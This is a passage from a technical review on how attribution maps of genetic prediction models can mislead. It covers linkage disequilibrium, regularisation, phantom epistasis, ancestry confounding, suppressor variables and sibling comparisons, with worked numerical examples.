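| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.045 | 24% | 0.0396 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 43% | 0.0385 |
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | 47% | 0.0382 |

In the bottom row, the weights shrink towards zero in the ratio 0.20 to 0.18, the same as the GWAS slopes. A heavily penalised model therefore goes back to ranking variants roughly as a GWAS does. Moving 43% of the weight to the wrong variant barely affects the accuracy (last column), so the error would go unnoticed.

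For a linear model, most of the methods in the previous section return the weight times the person's distance from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average at both variants would get scores of 0.075 and 0.056 from the model with λ = 1. Both scores are correct descriptions of the model. (Conditional Shapley values would be closer still to each other.)

Other common training habits, such as stopping early, have the same effect. If gradient descent starts from zero with a step size of 0.1 (on half the squared error), each step closes 19% of the remaining gap in the sum of the weights but only 1% of the gap in their difference. After 50 steps the sum has almost reached its final value, while the weights are still 0.14 and 0.06. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a typical rule, stopping training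 when validation accuracy had not improved for 12 passes through the data.

Dropout, which blanks out randomly chosen inputs during training, also spreads weight across linked SNPs. In a linear model with standardised inputs, blanking a fraction p of them acts on average like a ridge penalty of p/(1 − p). In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024) blanked 99% of the SNPs at each training step, which would correspond to a penalty of 99. Their network was not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that linked SNPs shared weight almost in proportion to their separate associations with the disease.

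More data helps as long as LD is imperfect, because a larger sample allows a weaker penalty, which moves the weight back to x₁. But it takes a lot of data. With 10,000 people and no penalty, each weight in the example would have a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than most SNPs' true effects and more than twice what it would be if the variants were independent.

### Perfect LD

If the correlation is 1, everyone has x₁ = x₂ and the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)·x₁. The weights (0.2, 0), (0, 0.2), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.3) all sum to 0.2, so they give the same predictions and no amount of data can distinguish them.

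With a ridge penalty, the result is an even split, because that makes the sum of squares smallest. With no penalty, the starting weights determine it. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference never moves from its initial value:

| Starting weights | Final weights |
| --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| 0.15 and −0.05 | 0.20 and 0 |
| −0.05 and 0.15 | 0 and 0.20 |

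The top row is the solution with the smallest sum of squares. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) notes that gradient descent reaches this solution when it starts from zero. Networks, however, start from random weights. In a fully connected network without a penalty or input dropout, the first-layer weights of two identical inputs get identical updates, so the initial random difference between them remains after training. One variant can therefore rank above another with identical inputs on the map because of the random starting weights.

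### Penalties that keep one variant

An L1 penalty adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) instead of the squared weights, and tends to set weights to exactly zero. Researchers like it because it gives a short list of variants. But for two variants in perfect LD, the penalty is the same for (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.2), so the result can depend on which variant the software updates first.

At a correlation of 0.9 and with unlimited data, L1 does better than ridge because it keeps x₁ and drops x₂. In a finite sample, a strong L1 penalty keeps whichever variant has the larger correlation with the trait in that sample. With 500 people, that would be x₂ about 15% of the time. Real SNPs are harder to separate. For an effect of 0.02, a neighbour with a correlation of 0.99 and a sample of 100,000 people, the neighbour would have the larger correlation with the trait in about one sample in three. The map would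 then show a single peak on the wrong variant and a score of zero on the causal one. That would be worse evidence than the ridge model's pair of peaks, even though it would look more decisive.

If both variants in the example had a true effect of 0.2, a modest L1 penalty would keep both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that an L1 penalty selects exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any correlation above zero.

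L1 penalties give unstable results in networks too. In *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020) trained a network with an L1 penalty on its first layer, using data from 10,000 simulated people with 10,000 SNPs, ten of them causal. Two runs that differed only in the random seed recovered different numbers of the causal SNPs among their top DeepLIFT scores. Sharma and colleagues call the two runs comparable in accuracy, though their validation losses of 0.25 and 0.31 are not very close. The simulated SNPs were correlated through ancestry but not through linkage, so the data lacked the nearly identical neighboring SNPs found on real chromosomes.

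### When the causal variant is not in the data

So far x₁ has been available to the model. Often the causal variant is missing, because the genotyping array does not measure it or because someone filtered it out. Call it z, and suppose the model has two tags, t₁ and t₂. Their correlations with z are 0.8 and 0.6, and their correlation with each other is 0.4. If z has an effect b on the trait, the least-squares weights solve

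w₁ + 0.4·w₂ = 0.8·b

0.4·w₁ + w₂ = 0.6·b

which gives w₁ = ⅔·b and w₂ = ⅓·b. The tags take over the effect of z and divide it two to one.

The weights of ⅔ and ⅓ don't result from a penalty or random seed, and a larger sample would only estimate them more precisely. The model captures 73% of the variance that z contributes, so it predicts well in new people from the same population. Any reasonable attribution method reports the two weights correctly, but they assign all of the credit to variants with no causal effect.

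The signs can also be wrong. If t₁ and t₂ have correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 with z, and 0.5 with each other, the weights become 0.87·b and −0.13·b. If z raises the risk of disease, the allele counted by t₂ is more common in people who are ill, and a GWAS would report it as a risk allele. The model gives it a negative weight because t₁ slightly overstates the dosage of z in people who carry both, and t₂ corrects for that. Someone reading the map could easily mistake t₂ for a protective variant.

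*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows the same dependence on missing inputs in data on loan applicants. The percentage of a person's accounts that carry a balance looked important for predicting default when it was the only input, but its importance was no longer distinguishable from zero once the model included other variables. The paper's method, UNIVERSE, computes a range of importance that should contain the true value even when key variables are missing. The user has to set an upper limit on the prediction error that the observed variables alone could have if the missing ones were held constant. That limit would have to be high for a disease influenced by thousands of unmeasured variants and life events, so the ranges would probably be too wide to single out a SNP.

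### Phantom epistasis

Two variants interact when the effect of one depends on the other, which geneticists call epistasis. Finding interactions is a main reason for using a network instead of a linear model, and Sharma and colleagues and Yelmen and colleagues both cite this motivation. But a causal variant missing from the data can produce a convincing interaction between two variants that tag it, even when every real effect is additive.

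Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, give a small example with eight chromosomes:

| Tag 1 | Tag 2 | Unmeasured causal variant | Chromosomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The causal allele occurs only on chromosomes that carry both tags, so its presence equals tag 1 × tag 2. In a population with these frequencies and random mating, a person's expected dosage of the causal allele is exactly half the product of the two tag dosages. A network that multiplies the tags will therefore predict better than any linear model. ISM or Shapley values will correctly show that the network's response to each tag depends on the other, even though there is no biological interaction. The two tags in this example are uncorrelated (r² = 0), so checking the LD between them would not reveal the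 problem.

de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out when this happens. The causal variant has to be in LD with at least one of the tags, the two tags together must not capture it completely by simple addition, and all three variants must be jointly in LD. If either tag is independent of the other two variants, the effect disappears. The trouble is that researchers can't check these conditions when the causal variant is unmeasured.

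They also measured how often these phantom interactions appear, using real genotypes from UK Biobank and a simulated trait with one additive causal variant. A test for interaction between two non-causal SNPs should give a false positive 5% of the time. With 250,000 people, a causal variant that explained 1% of the trait, and an r² of about 0.1 between the SNPs, the rate reached 28%. Some earlier studies tested only pairs with r² below 0.1 to avoid this problem, but these results show that the cutoff is not strict enough. Below 0.01, the excess false positives mostly disappeared, and pairs on different chromosomes gave only the expected 5%. Larger samples made the problem worse because the phantom interaction is a real feature of the data, and more people make it easier to detect.

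Linkage disequilibrium (LD) has produced apparent interactions between variants in published work. As Ignatieva and Ferreira recount, Hemani and colleagues reported 30 interactions between SNPs affecting the expression of 19 genes, all of which replicated in two other datasets. Wood and colleagues then used whole-genome sequencing data, which cover far more variants. Once they added the most strongly associated variant for each gene to the model, none of the interactions remained significant, and the original paper has since been retracted. Replication did not reveal the problem because the other datasets had the same LD.

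Not every interaction disappears in this way. *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping* reports 131 replicated interactions, of which 57 stayed significant after adjustment for single variants found by sequencing. Some of those 57 might still reflect the effects of rare variants that sequencing captured poorly, rather than true interactions, but it seems unlikely that all of them do.

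Kelemen and colleagues tested whether linkage disequilibrium (LD) can make networks appear to detect interactions between variants when there are none. They used the genotypes of 125,000 people from UK Biobank and simulated traits with 2,000 causal variants and purely additive effects. They then removed up to half of the causal SNPs that had good tags, and compared ordinary networks with the same networks without their nonlinear parts. The nonlinear networks were more accurate, by 1.6% of the accuracy of a standard additive score. When the researchers multiplied each dosage by a weight from a method that already accounts for LD, the advantage shrank to 0.2%, which could be due to chance.

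Kelemen and colleagues found that the nonlinear networks had an even larger advantage, 3.7%, when no causal SNPs were removed. Phantom epistasis in the strict sense cannot explain this because all the causal SNPs were present. They suggest that the nonlinear networks used LD to estimate the additive effects better, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Whatever the reason, a nonlinear network's advantage over a linear one does not prove that genes interact. On real traits, the nonlinear networks beat the linear ones by a median of about 7% but were still less accurate than the standard additive scores.

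Plant breeders have seen the same pattern. In *Phantom Epistasis in Genomic Selection*, models with interactions predicted flowering time in thale cress and seed weight in rice better than additive models did, but only when the markers were sparse. Simulated additive traits showed much the same pattern. This does not harm prediction and can even improve it, but it can mislead someone who infers an interaction from an attribution map. DeepGP's high score for type 2 diabetes near *PDIA5* might reflect an interaction, but the network received only a thinned set of SNPs, which makes phantom epistasis more likely.

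### What pruning and clumping do

Two standard ways to thin SNPs before training are pruning and clumping. Pruning ignores the trait. It moves a window along the chromosome and deletes one SNP from any pair whose r² exceeds a threshold. Clumping uses GWAS results. It keeps the SNP with the smallest p-value, deletes neighbours whose r² with it exceeds the threshold, and repeats with the SNP that has the smallest p-value among those left. In one of their simulations, Kelemen and colleagues clumped at an r² threshold of 0.5 within 500,000 letters.

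Thinning reduces the computation needed for training and gives a tidier map, but it does not identify which variant in a group is causal. In the earlier example, suppose the data include z as well as its two tags. The r² is 0.64 between z and t₁, 0.36 between z and t₂, and 0.16 between the tags. If t₁ has the smallest p-value, clumping at 0.5 deletes z and keeps both tags, and the network again gives t₁ two thirds of the effect and t₂ one third. With correlations this moderate, a large GWAS will usually give z the smallest p-value. But if a neighbour has a correlation of 0.99 with the causal SNP, the calculation for the L1 penalty applies again, and clumping could keep the wrong SNP a third of the time.

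A harmless variant can have the smallest p-value even when chance plays no part. In the simulation by Wang and Huang from the opening section, one did because it picked up part of the signal from two causal variants. Clumping with a low enough threshold (an r² of 0.05, say) would keep the harmless variant and delete both causal ones. Pruning can do equal damage because it uses no information about the trait.

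Even if the SNP kept from a group of linked variants is causal, its score may include the effects of other causal variants that were removed from the group. Whether or not the SNP is causal, its score reflects the network's use of all the variants it stands in for.

### Equally accurate models that use different variants

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tests how the choice among correlated SNPs affects a model. The researchers grouped SNPs in UK Biobank into clusters of close correlates and built 1,000 linear scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different random choice of one SNP per cluster. All 1,000 were about equally accurate for British participants, including those held out of training. A score built with the usual rule of keeping the most significant SNP in each cluster was slightly more accurate. In participants whom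 the researchers classed as non-British, accuracy varied much more, and the usual rule did no better than the random choices. A score's accuracy in one group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). LD differs between populations, so a SNP that tags a causal variant well in one population may tag it poorly in another.

If each of 100 regions contains two interchangeable variants, there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good models that use one variant from each region. When many good models disagree, statisticians call it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

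Testing on new people rarely distinguishes a model that uses only the causal variant from one that splits the weight evenly between that variant and a linked neighbour. Suppose the causal variant has an effect of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9 with its neighbour. In a test set of 25,000 people, the size that Kelemen and colleagues used, the expected difference in squared error between the two models is only about a third of its standard error, even when both are tested on the same people.

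Caraker and colleagues turned this into a theorem about ranking features. A ranking is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j, stable if retraining the model does not change it, and complete if it has no ties. No ranking can have all three properties when the features are correlated in such a way that one good model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They checked this proof by computer in the language Lean. They also note that in neural networks, how unevenly credit is split depends on the random starting weights.

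Ranking two correlated features is literally a coin flip only if the features are interchangeable, as two variants in perfect linkage disequilibrium (LD) would be. The variants x₁ and x₂ in the first example are not interchangeable, and enough data would reveal the difference between them.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the scores and report ties. For two variants in perfect LD, the average would approach 0.1 each, which fairly reflects what the data can support. But averaging doesn't make the scores causal. When z is missing, every run gives t₁ twice the weight of t₂, so the average is very stable but all the credit still goes to the wrong variants. If a SNP's high score changes with the seed, a researcher has good reason to distrust it, but a stable score is only weak evidence that the SNP is causal.

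### Reading a score as a score for the region

Totals for a group of linked variants are much more reliable than the individual scores. In the ridge example with a penalty of 0.1, the two weights added up to 95% of the true effect, although a quarter of the total was on the wrong variant. In perfect LD, every optimal model gives each person the same total for the pair, however it divides the weight. This works if researchers add up the signed scores within each person before averaging across people. Many studies average the absolute scores first, which stops opposite weights from cancelling out. The pair of weights (0.5, −0.3) would then look four times as important as (0.1, 0.1), although the two models make the same predictions for everyone.

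Some researchers already interpret their maps by region. In *Phenotype Prediction and Genome-Wide Association Study Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), Liu, Wang and colleagues used soybean data to train a network that scans the genome with filters 4 and 20 markers wide. They suggest reading its saliency values as scores for the markers inside a window. Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on data from 1,814 people with schizophrenia or related disorders and 7,325 people without. The networks often picked out different SNPs in high LD with one another, so the researchers counted SNPs with an r² above 0.5 as one signal.

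A single region can contain many candidate genes. Yelmen and colleagues found a signal on chromosome 3 whose top SNP lies in a gene called *USP19*. Eighteen protein-coding genes lie within 100,000 letters of at least one of the SNPs in the signal. Those SNPs are also associated with the activity of eleven genes in brain tissue, and six of those genes are not among the eighteen. An earlier study had linked the area to depression and other disturbances of mood, which makes it a reasonable place to look, but the map gives no grounds for preferring *USP19* to the other genes. A conventional GWAS of the same people found no significant association anywhere in the genome, so even the regional signal needs confirmation.

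The HLA region on chromosome 6 is the best-known example of extreme linkage disequilibrium (LD). It contains many immune genes and affects the risk of type 1 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases. Some of its haplotypes span millions of letters and well over a hundred genes, and have been inherited nearly intact. If a network trained on one of these diseases gives its highest score to a SNP in HLA, the causal variant could be a million letters away, far outside a window of 100,000. Researchers therefore need to set a region's boundaries by the LD around the SNP rather than by a fixed distance, and then use fine-mapping or experiments to look for the causal variant inside it.

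## Ancestry, family and study design as sources of false signals

When a false signal comes from linkage disequilibrium with a neighbouring causal variant, the attribution map still highlights roughly the right part of the genome. But a variant can also predict a disease when the nearest causal variant is on another chromosome, or when genes play no part in the disease. This happens when something else, such as ancestry, upbringing or the way researchers collected the data, is associated with both the variant and the disease. A network trained for prediction will use such a variant, and a faithful attribution map will highlight it.

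### Two populations in one dataset

Suppose a study pools 1,000 people from each of two populations. An allele has a frequency of 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The disease affects 5% of the first population and 10% of the second, perhaps because their diets differ, and the allele has no effect on it in either. Each person has two alleles, so the counts are:

| | Ill: this allele | Ill: other allele | Healthy: this allele | Healthy: other allele | Odds ratio |
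| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population 1 | 20 | 80 | 380 | 1,520 | 1.00 |
| Population 2 | 120 | 80 | 1,080 | 720 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 140 | 160 | 1,460 | 2,240 | 1.34 |

The pooled odds ratio is (140/160) / (1,460/2,240) ≈ 1.34. It exceeds 1 because ill people come disproportionately from population 2, where the allele is common. With about 12,000 people, this variant would typically pass the genome-wide significance threshold in an uncorrected GWAS, as would every other variant with a similar difference in frequency between the populations.

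Geneticists call this population stratification. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* gives the classic example of a GWAS of chopstick use. If the sample mixes people who eat with chopsticks and people who eat with forks, the GWAS will find many variants, all of which are markers of ancestry.

### How easily networks infer ancestry

A few variants together can predict ancestry accurately, even though one alone cannot. With 20 unlinked variants at the frequencies above, people in population 1 carry an average of 8 copies of the 20 alleles, and people in population 2 carry an average of 24. A cutoff of 16 copies assigns over 99% of people to the right population. A network that learned this rule could predict a risk of 5% for one group and 10% for the other, which is the most accurate prediction possible from these variants. An attribution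 method would then divide the five-percentage-point difference among 20 variants that have no effect on the disease.

Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026), in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*, trained networks to predict ancestry from dosages at 229,986 SNPs in 2,322 people from 24 populations. To limit overfitting, they used a Diet Network, in which a second network generates the first-layer weights from summary statistics about each SNP. They trained 15 models and blanked 99.5% of the SNPs at each training step, which left about 1,150 per person. When they applied the models to Canadian health studies and removed progressively more SNPs, most predictions stayed within the same continental group until nearly 99% of the SNPs were missing. Deleting the most obvious ancestry markers from a disease dataset would therefore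 do little to stop a network from inferring ancestry.

They then computed attribution scores with saliency, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a fast gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. To test the scores, they ranked each person's SNPs by score, shuffled the genotypes of more and more SNPs across people, and recorded how the models' accuracy fell. The table gives the area under that accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster.

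| Method | Highest scores shuffled first | Lowest scores shuffled first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradientSHAP | 0.036 | 0.878 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.036 | 0.878 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.039 | 0.877 |
| Saliency | 0.201 | 0.653 |

Shuffling in random order gave 0.481. All four methods therefore identified SNPs that the models relied on, though saliency did so less well, probably because the slope alone does not reflect which alleles the person carries.

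The researchers also compared the DeepLIFT scores with F_ST, a standard measure of how much allele frequencies differ between populations. F_ST runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (each population has only its own allele), and is about 0.17 in the two-population example. The ten SNPs with the highest attribution scores were all in the top 7% by F_ST. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the top 7% contains about 16,000 SNPs and the second network's input was each SNP's genotype frequencies in every population, which is nearly the same information used to calculate F_ST.

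Still, the shuffling test leaves little doubt that the maps describe the models well. The SNPs they highlight are markers of ancestry, and editing one at conception would not change where a person's ancestors lived. Readers are unlikely to mistake these SNPs for causes of ancestry, but a disease model can also use them to infer ancestry, and its map would look like a list of disease variants. Removing ancestry information can also make predictions worse, as *Comparison of machine learning methods for genomic prediction* points out, so researchers who choose models by accuracy will tend to keep the ones that use it.

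### Parents' genes and the choice of partner

A parent's genes can affect a child through the home as well as through inheritance. *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* (Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert, 2026) gives the example of an allele that makes parents more likely to smoke, which makes their children more likely to start. This is called an indirect genetic effect. Because children inherit their alleles from their parents, each extra copy in a child predicts, on average, one extra copy across the two parents combined (if people mate at random). A GWAS of the children therefore picks up the full effect of an allele that acts only through the parents, even though editing the child's copy would not change the child's outcome.

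Alleles that parents carry but do not pass on give some evidence of how large these effects are. *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes* describes an Icelandic study by Kong and colleagues that used polygenic scores for education, which are weighted sums of a person's allele dosages. A score made from the untransmitted alleles was about 30% as strongly associated with the children's education as the children's own score. *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions* notes that other researchers attribute part of such findings to population stratification and to how people choose partners, so the home may not explain the whole association.

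The choice of partner matters because people tend to have children with people like themselves, which geneticists call assortative mating. If tall people pair up, their children inherit height-raising alleles from both sides, and over the generations these alleles become correlated even when they are on different chromosomes. Each one then picks up some of the effect of all the others. Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, calculate that this inflates GWAS effects by a factor of roughly

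1 / (1 − h²ρ)

where h² is the trait's heritability and ρ is the correlation between partners. For height, with h² around 0.8 and ρ around 0.25, the factor is 1.25.

Assortative mating can inflate the apparent effects of variants that do affect height, and it can also make a variant predict a trait it doesn't affect. More educated people tend to have taller partners, so alleles that affect only height become associated with education. Under simplifying assumptions, Veller and Coop find that if partners match across two traits in both directions, an allele for one trait will appear to affect the other by about h²ρ times the size of a true effect. If the heritability (h²) is 0.5 and the correlation between partners (ρ) is 0.2, the false effect is about a tenth the size of a true one.

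If a model contained every causal variant for education, with accurate weights, the height alleles would not improve its predictions. Real models lack many of the causal variants and have inaccurate weights for the others, so correlated alleles on other chromosomes still improve the predictions a little.

### Laboratory batches and volunteers

Laboratories sometimes genotype patients and healthy controls at different times or on different equipment. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 30% in both groups, but the array used for the controls misses 5% of the copies. Its measured frequency in controls will be 28.5%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.08. Many real associations are no larger. A network can combine many such errors to predict which array a sample came from, much as it can predict ancestry.

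Attribution maps can help find these errors. They suit this task because the aim is to learn what the model relies on. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues report that some high-scoring SNPs in earlier Diet Network models differed between populations in unexpected ways. Inconsistencies in the genotyping data, which standard quality control had missed, caused these differences, and the researchers switched to a smaller dataset based on sequencing.

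The way people enter a study can also create associations. *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* cites the classic case, in which Berkson found a negative association between gallbladder inflammation and diabetes among hospital patients. Both conditions put people in hospital, so a patient without one was more likely to have the other.

Volunteering for a health study works in the same way. Suppose 6% of healthy people and 3% of ill people accept an invitation, and an allele adds one percentage point to both figures. Carriers are then overrepresented by a third among ill volunteers (4% against 3%) but only by a sixth among healthy ones (7% against 6%). In the study, the allele appears to raise the odds of disease by 14%, although it has no effect on the disease. (If the allele had multiplied both rates by the same factor, there would be no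 false association.)

Real alleles have much smaller effects on volunteering, but studies are very selective. Of nine million people invited to join UK Biobank, 5.5% took part, and they were healthier and better educated than the general population. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, weighted the participants to match a representative survey on 14 characteristics and repeated the GWAS of 19 traits. Of 1,690 significant associations, about 25% shrank by at least a fifth, and 17% grew by at least a fifth. They found no evidence that any effect changed direction. Some of the changes are probably noise, because the weighting cut the effective sample size from over 260,000 to about 100,000.

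Variants outside the sex chromosomes don't normally determine a person's sex, so testing them for association with sex is a useful check for false signals. *Assessing Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium in T2T-aligned 1000 genomes project* recounts that Pirastu and colleagues found 158 regions outside the sex chromosomes that were associated with sex among 2.46 million customers of the testing company 23andMe. They argued that some alleles affect men's and women's willingness to take part differently. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites two studies that found evidence against this explanation in UK Biobank. One traced many of these associations to array probes that also bind DNA from the sex chromosomes, and the other found no sign that genes affect participation differently in the two sexes. But when Schoeler and colleagues weighted their sample,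 18 of 49 variants known to be associated with sex had significantly weaker associations. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one the alleles don't affect anyone's sex.

### Suppressor variables

The misleading variants discussed so far were all associated with the disease in the data, but a variant can get a high attribution score even without such an association. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a brain recording in which one sensor picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best model gives both sensors weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal. In another of their examples, one input has a correlation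 of 0.83 with the outcome and the other 0.04, but the best classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first. An input that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input, without being associated with the outcome itself, is called a suppressor variable.

The same can happen with genotypes. Suppose the causal variant z is missing from the data and raises the trait by b (with everything standardised). Variant t is a tag with a correlation of 0.8 with z. It also happens to be more common in one population, whereas z is equally common everywhere. A third variant, a, on another chromosome, marks ancestry. It has a correlation of 0.5 with t and none with z or the trait. The least-squares weights solve

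w_t + 0.5·w_a = 0.8·b

0.5·w_t + w_a = 0

which gives w_t = 1.07·b and w_a = −0.53·b. The model uses a to subtract the part of t that reflects ancestry, and this raises the share of z's variance that it captures from 64% to 85%. A GWAS would correctly find no association for a. On an attribution map, a would have half the weight of the tag and would look protective.

Most attribution methods are affected. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out formulas for a case with one informative input and one suppressor. The best model's weight on the suppressor, relative to its weight on the informative input, is

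−c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. Gradients and partial dependence give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever c is not zero. So does the loss of accuracy after shuffling an input, which means that a test like the one on the Diet Network would confirm the suppressor as important. The model really does rely on it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the list to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and conclude that such scores cannot support claims about association, let alone cause.

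*A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* mentions a study by Day and colleagues in which variants outside the sex chromosomes were strongly associated with sex once the analysis adjusted for height. Height-raising alleles are about equally common in men and women. But among people of the same height, those with many such alleles are more likely to be women, because men are taller on average. A network that predicts sex from height and dosages would use these alleles, and in silico mutagenesis would show that adding one moves the prediction towards "female". The same edit in a real embryo would make the person slightly taller but would not change their sex. Disease models that combine dosages with blood tests or body measurements have the same problem.

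For linear models, the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues proposes a correction that replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the genotype example, this gives 0.8·b for t and exactly 0 for a, so the suppressor gets no credit. However, a GWAS would report these same slopes. For any least-squares model without a penalty, the correction returns each input's own association with the trait, so it restores credit to tags and ancestry markers that a multi-variant model had correctly ignored. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the correction to networks by applying it to a linear approximation around each input, and reports fewer false positives on a synthetic benchmark.

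*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes further and argues against calling a feature important unless it is statistically associated with the outcome. This rule would exclude suppressors, but in genetics it could also exclude causal variants, such as the two that cancelled each other out in Wang and Huang's simulation.

### Principal components

The most common correction for ancestry uses principal components, the directions along which the genotypes in a dataset vary most. Each component is a weighted sum of dosages. With enough variants, the first component in the two-population example would separate the populations almost perfectly. A GWAS that includes this component as a covariate effectively compares people within each population, where the odds ratio is 1, so the false association disappears.

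Principal components capture broad differences in ancestry well but can miss finer structure, such as differences between regions of one country. Young (2024), in *Genome-wide association studies have problems due to confounding*, says that they often fail to remove all confounding. Kelly and colleagues add that they are not thought to remove indirect genetic effects or the results of assortative mating.

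Kelly and colleagues also tested how much components help in practice. They built polygenic scores from UK Biobank participants who described themselves as White, then compared pairs of people in which only one person had the disease. For each disease, they measured how often that person had the higher score, both in unrelated pairs and in pairs of siblings. For coronary artery disease, this happened in 57.3% of unrelated pairs and 53.8% of sibling pairs, so the score lost 48% of its advantage over chance among siblings. Some loss is inevitable because siblings share much of their DNA, but if ancestry contributes to the loss, correcting for ancestry should reduce it.

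| Trait | Loss with no correction | With 16 components | With 16 components and a mixed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 34% | 23% | 25% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Prostate cancer | −24% | −6% | −22% |
| Education (high or low) | 64% | 60% | 61% |

A mixed model also accounts for how closely each pair of participants is related. With this model, the loss of accuracy among siblings shrank for four of the five traits, but a formal test found no difference between the methods. Some of the samples were small (147 pairs of siblings for prostate cancer), so a modest benefit is possible. For education at least, most of the loss clearly remained after correction.

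### Components as inputs to a network

Researchers often add measures of ancestry, such as these components, to a network's inputs, as in DeepGP. The network can then easily get information about ancestry from these measures, but the ancestry markers remain among its inputs, and a penalty on the weights encourages it to use both.

In a linear model, markers can carry part of the ancestry effect even when ancestry is itself an input. Suppose ancestry affects the trait and no variant does. The inputs are one component that measures ancestry perfectly and 20 markers with the frequencies from the two-population example. With the same ridge penalty of 0.1 as in the previous section, 41% of the model's use of ancestry goes through the markers. With 100 markers, the share is 78%. It rises because the ridge penalty depends on the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when the weight is spread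 over more inputs, and real datasets have thousands of markers.

Exempting the component from the penalty would solve the problem in this example, because the markers would get no weight. In practice, the markers would still get weight for any ancestry that the components miss.

Another option is to regress out the components before training, by predicting each variant's dosage from the components and keeping only the remainder. In ordinary linear regression, this gives the same estimate as including the components as covariates, as Veller and Coop note. But the equivalence does not extend to networks. In the two-population example, the average dosages are 0.4 and 1.2. Subtracting them leaves these values:

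| Dosage | Remainder in population 1 | Remainder in population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Both columns average zero when weighted by how common each dosage is, so a linear model cannot learn ancestry from them. But no value appears in both columns, so a nonlinear network could identify the population from a single variant. Real components are continuous, so the values would reveal the population less clearly. Kelly and colleagues warn in general terms that nonlinear models could exploit confounding that a linear correction cannot remove. Regressing the components out of the trait as well would help, because knowing the population would then improve the prediction only through whatever the components had missed.

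### Comparing siblings

Full siblings have the same parents and therefore the same ancestry. Chance determines which of a parent's two alleles each child inherits, so genetic differences between siblings are close to a natural experiment. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) used this design on 178,076 siblings in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. For each SNP, they calculated how far each person's allele count deviated from the family average. If one sibling has two copies of an allele and the other has one, the deviations are +0.5 and −0.5. They then tested whether these deviations were associated with differences in the trait, and compared the results with an ordinary GWAS of the same people.

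The within-family effects were 47% smaller for education, about 50% smaller for depressive symptoms (with a wide margin of error, 18% to 82%), 19% smaller for smoking and 10% smaller for height. For 17 of the 25 traits, including body mass index and blood pressure, there was little evidence of a difference. Confounding by ancestry and family therefore seems serious for behavioural traits and less so for most clinical measurements. These figures are averages over many variants in GWAS that already corrected for principal components, so they are weak evidence about a network trained without such correction.

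Comparing ill and healthy siblings removes stratification and the indirect effects of parents, but siblings can still affect each other. Selection into the study can also distort the results, and so can batch effects if laboratories handled the ill and healthy siblings separately. Veller and Coop show that assortative mating and population structure can also bias within-family estimates through other causal variants on the same chromosome, though they expect this bias to be small in humans.

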